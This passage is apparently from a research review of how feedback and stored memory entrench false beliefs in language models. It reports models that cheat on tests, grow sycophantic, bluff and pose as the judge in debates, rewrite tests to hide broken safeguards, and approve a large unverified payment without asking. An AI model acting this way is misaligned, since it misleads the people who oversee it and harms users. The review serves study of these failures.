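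The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining cheating, which left 146 honest examples. They then deleted the instruction to cheat from the prompts and trained the model on these examples. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than it had before this training. When they left the instruction in the prompts, training on honest solutions made the model cheat less.

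Their explanation is that the examples taught the model to think about cheating. In half of the examples, the model's reasoning mentioned the test cases. In 32% the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noticed that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test and then decided to begin with the correct logic. Training on such an example makes both the reasoning about a workaround and the honest ending more likely.

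This could increase cheating overall. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10% of its solutions and cheats in half of those, but in only 2% of the rest. It then cheats 6.8% of the time. Training on only honest examples might halve its chance of cheating in each situation but raise the share of solutions in which it thinks about the tests to 50%. It would then cheat 13% of the time.

The same training can have the opposite effect on a model that already cheats a lot. If a model thinks about the tests in 90% of its solutions and cheats in 70% of those, it cheats about 63% of the time. If training reduces how often it thinks about the tests to the same 50%, and again halves its chance of cheating in each situation, it would cheat about 18% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, did cheat less after the researchers trained them on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions.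 But every model they tested cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

The researchers also considered whether the cause was a hidden trace of the instruction in the honest solutions, one that only a copy of the same model could pick up. They tested this by training other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o also began to cheat more, so a hidden trace can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini itself, and a trace may have contributed to that.

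One reader of the post suggested that the filtering might have left mainly problems on which cheating was awkward. Thinking about cheating without doing it might then be the most dishonest response those problems allowed, so the examples would still push the model towards dishonesty. The researchers replied that choosing from ten solutions had often let them keep problems on which the model usually cheated. Another reader wondered whether the automatic judge had missed some cheating. The researchers had checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three missed cases. They had also seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

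The most direct test would be to delete the reasoning and train only on the final programs. If cheating still increased, the researchers' explanation would be wrong or incomplete. They agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it. The reasoning was also less suspicious overall than the most quotable examples. When a reader asked for a random sample of ten, the researchers judged seven innocent.

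The model learned a wrong lesson from honest examples, but the experiment gives no evidence that the lesson became entrenched. Nobody measured what the model believed about its grader, and one reader expected that much longer training on the same kind of examples would eventually reduce the cheating. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

### When people reward agreement

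Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when the view is wrong. It could come from the model's false belief that people want agreement more than accuracy. If so, and if such beliefs become entrenched, honest corrections would make the model more sycophantic.

Training on people's preferences often does make models more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when this happens. They start from a standard result, which is that ideal RLHF multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(k × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number k measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If every reply that agrees with the user's mistake earns d points more than every reply that corrects it, then

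new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × exp(k·d).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the evidence. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training. If agreement earns one point more than correction, that share rises to 54% at k = 1 and 90% at k = 3. If correction earns one point more, it falls to 14% at k = 1 and 2% at k = 3. The effect is small when a model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user says, because training has few replies of the other kind to reinforce.

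The difference in reward comes from the people who compare replies. They may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake and honestly prefer the reply that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second problem is worse when the same person writes the question and rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average log-odds of winning decide which kind of reply gets the higher reward on average. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply to each of nine possible corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth, especially clear one only 1% of the time. The agreeing reply wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.1, so corrections get a slightly higher reward on average.

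Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

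They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that feedback can reduce sycophancy when it rewards correction. It also means that some of the increase in sycophancy after RLHF does not come from the model misreading its grader. Where the reward favoured agreement, a model that concluded that its grader liked agreement would be right about the grader but wrong about what its developers wanted.

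Stronger training can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose all corrections earn 0 points, 98% of agreeing replies earn −1, and the other 2%, perhaps some unusually charming ones, earn 4. Agreement earns much less on average, and at k = 0.5 its share falls from 30% to 24%. But exp(k × reward) grows quickly with k for the replies that earn 4, so agreement's share rises to 38% at k = 1 and 96% at k = 2. Developers who stopped early would think they had fixed the problem. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, but their experiments don't show how common they are.

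They also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. When all replies of each kind earn the same reward, the penalty is d. In the first example, subtracting one point from every agreeing reply would keep agreement at 30%, so the existing sycophancy would remain. They have not tested this remedy, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. A real system would also need a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector missed.

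Research on the inner workings of language models suggests that sycophancy may not depend on a belief about the overseer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how a user's opinion affects a model's answer. A few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, pass on the opinion early, which then biases the model's retrieval of the answer. Disabling these heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

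A model of this kind could be sycophantic without any belief about what its developers want, much as a person's estimate can drift towards a number someone has just mentioned. Training that rewarded correction could then weaken the user's influence directly, and the model would have no false belief for the corrections to strengthen. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues measured what their models believed about people's wishes, so their work leaves open whether some sycophancy comes from such a belief.

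### What a debater learns from a verdict

A judge's verdict in a debate is harder to interpret than a correction of a particular statement. The losing debater doesn't learn whether its argument was false, irrelevant or hard to follow. Suppose a critic finds a real error in a long proof, but the judge can't follow the explanation and honestly votes for the proof. The verdict then penalises the critic for finding the kind of error that the people who set up the debate wanted it to find.

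Repeated verdicts of this kind could change the critic even if it had no beliefs about the judge. Suppose its true but difficult objections win 40% of the time and its vivid but false ones win 60%. If a win earns 1 point, false objections earn 0.2 points more on average. The formula for sycophancy implies that training with k = 10 would multiply the odds of a false objection by e², or about 7.4. A critic that made both kinds equally often at first would then make false ones 88% of the time.

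A critic that did reason about the judge could also become entrenched in a false belief. Suppose it thinks the judge either wants the truth and would accept 90% of its true arguments, or cares mainly about style and would accept 30% of them. It starts out 10% confident that the judge cares mainly about style. In fact the judge wants the truth but can follow only 40% of the arguments. After ten true arguments, six of which lose, the odds on "cares mainly about style" are

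(1/9) × (0.7/0.1)⁶ × (0.3/0.9)⁴ ≈ 161,

and the critic is 99.4% confident of something false. If it had known that a judge who wants the truth would accept only 40% of its arguments, the same verdicts would have lowered its confidence to about 8%. The manager's assistant made a similar mistake when it overrated its own accuracy. The critic overrates the judge's ability to follow its arguments.

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives some idea of what models learn from verdicts in practice. One of Google's Gemini models played both a solver, which answered math problems, and a critic, which argued that the answers were wrong. A weaker model voted eight times on each answer. If six votes supported the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

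The solver benefited from having a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a solver that faced the judge alone and 77.3% for one whose answers a program checked against the correct ones. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near the peak as training continued, whereas the accuracy of the solver without a critic declined. That solver had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

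The critic learned a more mixed lesson. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to important errors. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did, because a critic scores nothing when all eight votes support the solver, even if the solver is right. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims in the solver's work, which was useful. It also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in the problems, which sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

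With an even weaker judge, which could not reason at length before voting, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions, although the solver also began to use emphatic and accusatory language.

Even with the standard judge, critics in early trials learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words. But a word limit makes it harder for a critic to explain a subtle error, so more true arguments may fail to convince the judge.

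Another of their experiments comes closest to the case of a true but unconvincing argument. They trained a critic to say accurately whether solutions were correct, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was stubborn or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. The judge's verdicts were a poor guide to how the critic should argue for the truth.

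Verdicts can also push debaters towards the truth. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it still learned to answer correctly during training, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. Solving the problems was evidently an easier way to win than defending errors. A critic they told to mislead the weaker judge did not improve in the same way and was still inventing errors late in training.

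None of these experiments tested entrenchment, because the researchers did not measure what the debaters believed about the judge. The earlier debate studies they review mostly examined whether judges and debaters reached the right answers. To test entrenchment directly, researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method. They could train two copies of a debater on documents that make opposite claims about what the judge rewards, then give both copies honest verdicts for many rounds. If the false belief became entrenched, its influence on the debater's arguments would grow with further verdicts.

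## Corrections carried in conversation and stored memory

Most people correct a language model by telling it what they want, rather than by changing its weights through training. Their remark stays in the conversation and affects later replies. Many systems also let an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, keep notes between conversations, so a single remark can affect how the agent treats someone long afterwards.

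### A note about small chores

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results from a project folder. The model asked whether to go ahead, and the user replied that there was no need to check. The model deleted the files and wrote a note that this user did not want it to ask for confirmation before acting. In a later session, the user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model applied the configuration in all ten trials with the note, but raised the problem in all ten trials without it.

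Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *The Memory Trap*. The title is their term for what happens when an agent takes a lesson from a harmless interaction and applies it where it doesn't fit. They gave each model 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time the model asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected in one of six ways. The model then finished the chore and wrote a note. Each model completed 120 sessions.

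The researchers loaded these notes into fresh sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, half of them from everyday life. In 200 tasks, the agent could discover a reason to consult the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would reveal a problem. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without consulting or checking. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

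Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time without memory, but in 35% to 81% of episodes with their own notes, depending on the model and type of task. Notes from coding chores had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks. The users had objected only to questions, but the agents also skipped checks they could have run without disturbing anyone.

The effect was much smaller in some newer models. On the 200 tasks where the agent could consult the user, the average rates of unsafe action were:

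| Model | No memory | Full record of the chore | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

GPT-5.6, the only model in the study from another company, also acted unsafely more often with its notes than without them.

### Errors in writing a note and in using it

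An agent can make an error when it writes a memory or when it later uses one. Liang and colleagues separate these errors by comparing sc(H), the situations in which the user's original request applies, with sc(m), the situations the memory covers as written. The agent makes a write-time error if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), such as when a user says "no need to check with me" about one deletion and the agent records it as a rule about all actions. It makes a read-time error if it acts on the memory in a situation that neither set includes.

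Errors were very common when notes were first written. The researchers rated the scope of each instruction and each note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. When users instead said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes limited this priority to the task at hand.

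The full record of a chore can't be broader than the chore itself, so if it leads to an unsafe action, the model made the error when reading the record. Sonnet 4.6 made such errors in a third of episodes. For Opus 4.8, the record and the note caused equal harm on average, so its habit of writing broad notes may have added little harm.

Narrower notes were almost as dangerous as broad ones, so the notes' wording seems to explain little of the remaining harm. Notes in the lower three levels of the scale led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6's notes still made it less safe, although only 15% of its notes about permission contained a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a note is safe just by reading it. Perhaps a short note looks more like an instruction than the same remark in a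 long record, but the experiments don't test this.

### Requests for criticism and for kindness

The same study also examined users' remarks about feedback. Some users described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as failing an exam after a term of generous marking, and were frustrated that nobody had corrected them. The agents often took this as a rule to look for faults. The researchers then asked the agents to comment on 40 sound arguments. Opus 4.7 asserted a flaw in about 1% of these without memory and 60% with its notes. It had praised one business argument for rejecting a false choice, but called the same move a straw man when it had a note from a student who wanted strict marking.

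Requests for kindness had the opposite effect. After users described a loss and asked for comfort, Sonnet 4.6 became more sycophantic without any change to its weights, preferring the user's poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%.

Agents also overgeneralised from their own successful work. In ten sessions, each agent updated an outdated test of a correct program. It then faced 50 programs with broken safeguards, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. This time the failing tests were right and the programs were wrong. In 82% of episodes, Sonnet 5 with its notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, notes from the same sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

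Liang and colleagues designed all these tasks to fall outside the original request, so the percentages do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The interactions were short and scripted. The system also loaded each memory automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have to pick the relevant note from a long history.

### A new false belief

The users in these experiments were honest, but the agents drew a false conclusion about what the users wanted. This was a new error rather than the strengthening of an old one. Without memory, most of the agents nearly always consulted the user or checked, so there was no existing error for the user's remark to strengthen. Each permission note also came from a single chore, and the researchers measured what the agents wrote and did, not how confident they were.

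Repeated objections could entrench an agent's wrong model of its user if the agent misjudged why people object to its questions. Suppose it assumes that its user either wants it to ask only before important actions or never wants it to ask. It starts out 5% confident that the user never wants it to ask. It expects the first kind of user to object to 30% of needless questions about small chores and the second kind to object to 90%, so each objection triples the odds that the user never wants it to ask. One objection raises its confidence to 14%, and five in a row raise it to 93%.

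If people who care about important actions actually object to 90% of questions about small chores, these objections don't help the agent tell which kind of user it has. The agent would still become more confident in its false belief with each objection. Each accepted question would divide the odds of that belief by 7, but if the user accepted only one in ten, the belief would still grow stronger. Once the agent stopped asking, it could also no longer learn that a question about a payment was welcome, much as the manager's assistant learned nothing more after it went silent.

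The closest evidence on repetition comes from the repaired tests. Sonnet 4.6's notes led it to hide 52% of the broken safeguards after one repair session and 99% after fifteen. Opus 4.7 went from 11% after one session to 70% after five and stayed near that level. Opus 4.8 reached 41% after ten sessions but fell to 18% after fifteen. Each figure is based on only six notes, and the repetitions were successful repairs rather than remarks from an overseer. The results suggest that more harmless experience can strengthen an overly broad rule, but not that it always does.

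### What a later correction must reach

Suppose the user discovers the $1.2 million payment and tells the agent, "You should have asked me about that." Liang and colleagues did not test this kind of correction. If the agent apologises but leaves its note unchanged, the next session will start with the same rule. If it adds "ask before payments", it may still cancel a medical appointment without checking. To undo the error, the agent would have to restore the condition its note left out, that the user was talking about a small chore.

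The correction must also reach anything the agent has since concluded from the note. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with ordinary facts in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* Their assistant received 24 facts about suppliers, six of them wrong, and stored its own conclusions as it answered questions. The corrections arrived 20 steps after the wrong facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the researchers removed it.

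An agent can correct a fact without rebuilding every conclusion that depended on it. In these tests, only about a quarter of the dependent conclusions were wrong after a correction, because the rest had enough other support. When a language model recorded which memories supported each conclusion, it captured only about half of the dependencies in the longest chains of reasoning, but this was enough to find 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair.

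Even a stored correction may have no effect. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. Two of them returned both a cancelled policy and its replacement, ranked the cancelled one higher, and led agents to the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. According to *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), a model may fail to use the current fact even when the system identifies it correctly, depending on how the system presents it.

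Models also recognise that a memory is outdated more often than they act on the change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STALE* with 400 pairs of remarks, in which the second remark made the first out of date without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work, then later mentions a broken leg. On the simpler pairs, Qwen3.5-27B recognised the change 76% of the time when asked directly, but took it into account in only 39% of ordinary requests. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. One memory system, LightMem, often recalled the old entry when the new remark arrived, but marked only 3.3% of these entries for updating.

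In such cases the correction may still be present inside the model. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models conversations in which a user's preference changed. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference, a simple classifier reading its internal state still assigned the current preference an average probability of 85%. The model had kept the update but failed to select it, because its attention favoured the old preference.

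Mentioning an old preference can revive it, even when the mention is meant to cancel it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer 14.8% of the time after a remark that the preference was no longer current, and 36.7% of the time when the researchers moved that remark closer to the question. GPT-4o did not give the old answer with the remark in either position. Stronger models fail when the history is complicated enough. Given logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Opus 4.8 in 18, though both answered all 40 correctly when given the current state.

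### Repeating a call that has just failed

Copying can make a correction backfire even when the model has no view of its overseer. When an agent uses a tool, the surrounding program usually adds the agent's command and any error message to the conversation, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record made small models more likely to repeat a failed command.

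Let C be the conversation before the command, a the command and e the error message. The corrective gain is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, e),

where π is the probability that the model writes the command. If G is positive, the error message has done its job. If G is negative, the record has made the model more likely to write the same command again, which Gumaan calls feedback inversion.

G was negative on average for all six models, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It averaged −17.4 for tool commands, or about −1 per token (a word or part of a word), which multiplies the odds of writing each token by about 2.8. Gumaan compared the failed command with three alternatives, including the correct one, and found that the failed command's share of the probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. A model that always chose the likeliest next token would have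 written the exact failed command in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, n, which acknowledged the command without saying whether it had worked. This splits the effect into two parts:

copying = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C, a, e) − log π(a | C, a, n)

−G = copying + meaning

For the smallest model, copying contributed 21.7 and meaning 2.2, for a total of 23.9. Across all the models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test, with faulty computer programs instead of tool commands, the meaning of the error message had a small effect in the right direction, but copying outweighed it.

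The error becomes more likely after accurate feedback, and a second and third failure of the same command strengthen the effect. This resembles entrenchment, but a false belief about an overseer isn't needed to explain it. Most of the increase appears even when the reply contains no judgement for a model to misread. Quoting the failed command in the error message made repetition more likely, while making the message shorter or more detailed changed almost nothing.

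The cause also explains which remedies worked. Telling the model not to repeat failed commands had no measurable effect on repetition. Replacing the command in the record with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well. In a test of a 500-million-parameter model on 24 tasks, deleting the attempt altogether was the worst option. It raised the share of failed commands that repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 80%, because the model saw the same conversation as before and gave the same answer. Blocking the failed command outright cut the share to 8% but did not increase the number of tasks the model completed.

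In the memory experiments, the error spread from deleting a file to approving a payment, so it can't have come from copying a command. The two failures may also respond differently to model size. Within each model family, Gumaan found a weaker effect in larger models, but did not test any near the size of today's leading systems.

### Abandoning an answer along with one reason for it

Language models can make the opposite mistake to human belief perseverance and give up a conclusion that other evidence still supports. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models for this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*

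In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate had the highest score, so the answer had to change.

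All the models answered correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time on average when the answer had to change, but only 46.7% of the time when it had to stay the same. The first figure may overstate how well they handled the withdrawal, because a model that wrongly took it to rule out B and then picked the best remaining answer would get every changed answer right and every unchanged one wrong. Some of the models' written explanations contained this mistake.

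An overseer's corrections could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an assistant thinks its user likes short replies because she once said so and because she always shortens its drafts. If she explains that her remark was about only one email, her edits are still good evidence that she likes short replies. An assistant that ignored those edits would start writing long replies again.

Results varied greatly by model and task. When the original choice was still right, Llama-3.1-8B kept it 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17%. Having the models write out some reasoning first raised the average from 46.7% to 74.5%, while asking them to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 percentage points across four sets of tasks. Training on examples of a task raised accuracy on its unchanged answers by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task, but training on the candidate task alone added only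 2 to 6 points on the other three.

Some models also keep an answer after the premises supporting it have changed. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) edited the premises of short logic problems and found that two small Qwen models kept their original answer in 60% of the cases where it had been right but the edit made it wrong. It tested only 20 or 30 problems per model, but Park and colleagues found something similar with one of the same models, Qwen3-4B. On a set of logic problems, it was right in only 15% of the cases where the answer had to change. On the candidate task, however, it made every necessary change but kept only 29% of the answers it should have kept. The same model can therefore overreact to a withdrawal in one task and underreact in another.

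## Ways for a learner to revise its feedback model

After ten rounds of honest feedback, the manager's assistant was 98.6% sure that he disliked criticism, because it assumed that only 10% of its warnings were false. A little doubt about its own accuracy would have been enough to correct this. Suppose the assistant again starts 10% confident that he dislikes criticism, but now believes that, if he wants accuracy, there is a 5% chance that 60% of its warnings are false. The manager again corrects six warnings and accepts four.

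| Explanation | Starting confidence | Probability of the ten responses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He dislikes criticism | 0.100 | 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.00042 | 0.0000419 |
| He wants accuracy, and 10% of warnings are false | 0.855 | 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0000007 | 0.0000006 |
| He wants accuracy, and 60% of warnings are false | 0.045 | 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.00119 | 0.0000537 |

Dividing the first product by the sum of all three gives 44% confidence that he dislikes criticism. If the same mixture of responses continues, that confidence falls to 22% after twenty rounds and 9% after thirty.

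The false belief, "dislikes criticism", gains probability at first because six corrections in every ten rounds nearly rule out the assistant's old opinion of itself. The two remaining explanations share the probability this frees, and "dislikes criticism" started with more than twice as much as the true explanation. After that, each correction multiplies the odds of the false belief against the true explanation by 4/3 and each acceptance halves them, so every ten rounds multiply the odds by about 0.35. The odds now tend to fall instead of rise because the assistant's list of explanations includes the true one, and by Berk's theorem its belief eventually converges on that explanation.

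Recovery is slow because the two surviving explanations predict fairly similar rates of correction. If the assistant had put the chance that it was unreliable at 0.1% instead of 5%, it would have needed about 45 rounds just to make the two explanations equally likely. It must also keep giving warnings, because two corrections at the very start would raise its confidence in the false belief to 72%, and its confidence would stay there if it stopped.

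If the assistant considers every possible error rate, and every rate at which a manager who dislikes criticism might object, then a manager who dislikes criticism and objects to 60% of warnings fits the count of corrections exactly as well as one who wants accuracy and has an assistant that is wrong 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, and it stays 1 however many more corrections the assistant receives.

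### The limits of learning goals and habits together

This is a small case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found in splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner. Most of their paper explains why preferring the simplest combination that fits the behaviour does not help.

Applying a planner to a goal generates behaviour, so a combination of the two that fits someone's behaviour can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd combinations are hardly more complex than that. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner simply outputs what she does. In another, her only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what she does. A sensible account has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. A rule that favours simplicity will therefore tend to select an absurd account. It also can't distinguish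 a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the description.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim about sensible accounts with examples and call it a conjecture. Complexity also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. For the standard models of behaviour, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exactly how far a person can depart from the model before the inferred goal is wrong.

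Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, added such assumptions and tried to learn people's goals and planners together. They simulated twelve kinds of walker on small grids with good and bad squares. Some walkers were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the twelve also made Boltzmann-style random mistakes. A neural network learned how each walker planned, on the assumption that a walker plans the same way on every grid. In one version, the learner was also given the walker's goals on 7,000 of 8,000 grids. In the other, it was given none, but the network started out imitating a perfect planner, which amounts to assuming that people are roughly rational.

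The researchers scored each learner by the percentage of the best possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals. The learner with some known goals averaged 89.5%, and the learner without any averaged 86.4%. The same network averaged 79.7% under the assumption of Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% under the assumption of perfect rationality.

However, the network planned imprecisely. When the walker was perfectly rational, an exact planning algorithm that assumed perfect rationality scored 98.1%, while the learner with known goals scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the imprecision lowered performance more than learning the biases raised it. Their figures are slightly more favorable to learning than that. When the walker made random mistakes, the exact algorithm's score could fall as low as 8.7%, so precision helped only if the assumption of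 rationality was roughly right.

Joint learning is a remedy for mistaking a habit for a preference, as the robot did with the short-sighted walker. These experiments recorded the learner's best guess but not its confidence, so they can't show whether joint learning prevents entrenchment. Joint learning also depends on finding the right level of detail. Horter and colleagues object that most earlier methods estimate how rational people are in a situation as a whole, which discounts unbiased answers along with biased ones.

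### Reasons that a learner can check

A learner can use a person's reasoning to choose between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but anyone who could follow her reasoning would know which goal she had.

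The manager could also give his reasons. If he says that the missing clause is on the next page, the assistant can look. Suppose his explanations let it establish that the six warnings he corrected were false and the four he accepted were true. A manager who wanted accuracy would have responded exactly this way. One who objected to 80% of warnings regardless of their truth would have had a probability of only 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.0004, of doing so. The odds that he dislikes criticism therefore fall by a factor of about 2,400. This works even for the original assistant, which overestimates its own accuracy, because it no longer has to guess how many of its warnings were false.

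A reason is less useful if the learner can't check it. A manager who dislikes criticism may dispute the facts rather than admit it, because that seems more polite. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A reason also helps only if the learner can represent it, so "Mind my sleeve" would mean nothing to the robot that knew about laptops but not about clothes.

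### Questions that divide the explanations

A question is useful to the extent that rival feedback models predict different answers. Asking the manager whether he welcomes criticism would reveal little. If 95% of managers who want accuracy say yes, and so do 85% of those who dislike criticism, then a "yes" lowers the odds that he dislikes criticism by only about 11%.

The assistant would learn much more by confirming that a problem is real before raising it. A manager who wants accuracy will accept a confirmed warning, while the assistant expects one who dislikes criticism to accept it only 20% of the time. Each acceptance divides the odds of the assistant's false belief that its manager dislikes criticism by five. Even if the assistant starts out 98.6% sure, five accepted warnings in a row lower its confidence to about 2%. Ordinary corrections would have kept strengthening the belief, so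 a belief that resists one kind of feedback may still change quickly in response to another.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyse when an observer has to test people instead of just watching them. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and the observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user perceives a share u of successes as successes, and also perceives a share v of failures as successes. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, then she experiences success with probability

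ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ).

For example, suppose half of a restaurant's meals are good. A diner remembers 90% of the good meals as good, but also 30% of the bad ones, so she remembers 60% of all the meals as good. From then on, she chooses exactly as an unbiased diner would if 60% of the meals were good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can't distinguish between these two diners, no matter how many of their choices it sees. In their simulations, programs that saw up to 800 choices per user identified the biased users no better than a coin toss.

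A different bias leads people to discount failures of an option they already believe in. The observer can test for it by making the favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. After 16 forced failures, the two types of simulated user hardly ever made the same choice. The test reveals nothing about the diner's kind of bias if she never remembers a bad meal as good.

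Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real people, and that observers should never fabricate outcomes. The assistant's confirmed warnings avoid both problems because they are true and the manager welcomes them. The study measured whether an observer could tell a bias from a preference, but not whether an observer already sure of the wrong answer would recover.

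### Predicting the next correction

A learner can also test its feedback model by predicting what its overseer will do next. The original assistant comes to expect an objection rate of 80% but sees 60%, so it should suspect that an explanation is missing. The robot arm that learned less from pushes it couldn't explain relied on this kind of check. A hard-coded shutdown rule can limit the damage after a failed check, but it doesn't fix the faulty feedback model.

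Passing the check proves much less than failing it. Shah and colleagues also tried a version of their learner that started with no known goals and no assumption that people are roughly rational. It predicted the walkers' moves on new grids better than any other version. For the perfectly rational walker, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that began as a perfect planner. Yet pursuing the goals it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. The learner had found a combination of goal and planner that reproduced the walkers' behaviour but was almost useless for explaining what they wanted.

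The assistant can improve its check by predicting which warnings the manager will correct instead of how many. If he dislikes criticism, he should object to true warnings as often as false ones. His responses to a few warnings that the assistant knows to be true or false would expose the error in its model.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can change what a training example is evidence of by changing the text around it. A language model has no explicit list of explanations that developers could extend instead.

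In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem, and the model praised the user, confirmed the answer and then worked through the problem. Every confirmation was honest, but the model also learned to confirm wrong answers. The researchers then added a line to each training prompt that told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and left the line out when they tested the model. Most instructions of this kind made the model less sycophantic than training without them, but also slightly less accurate on the same type of problem.

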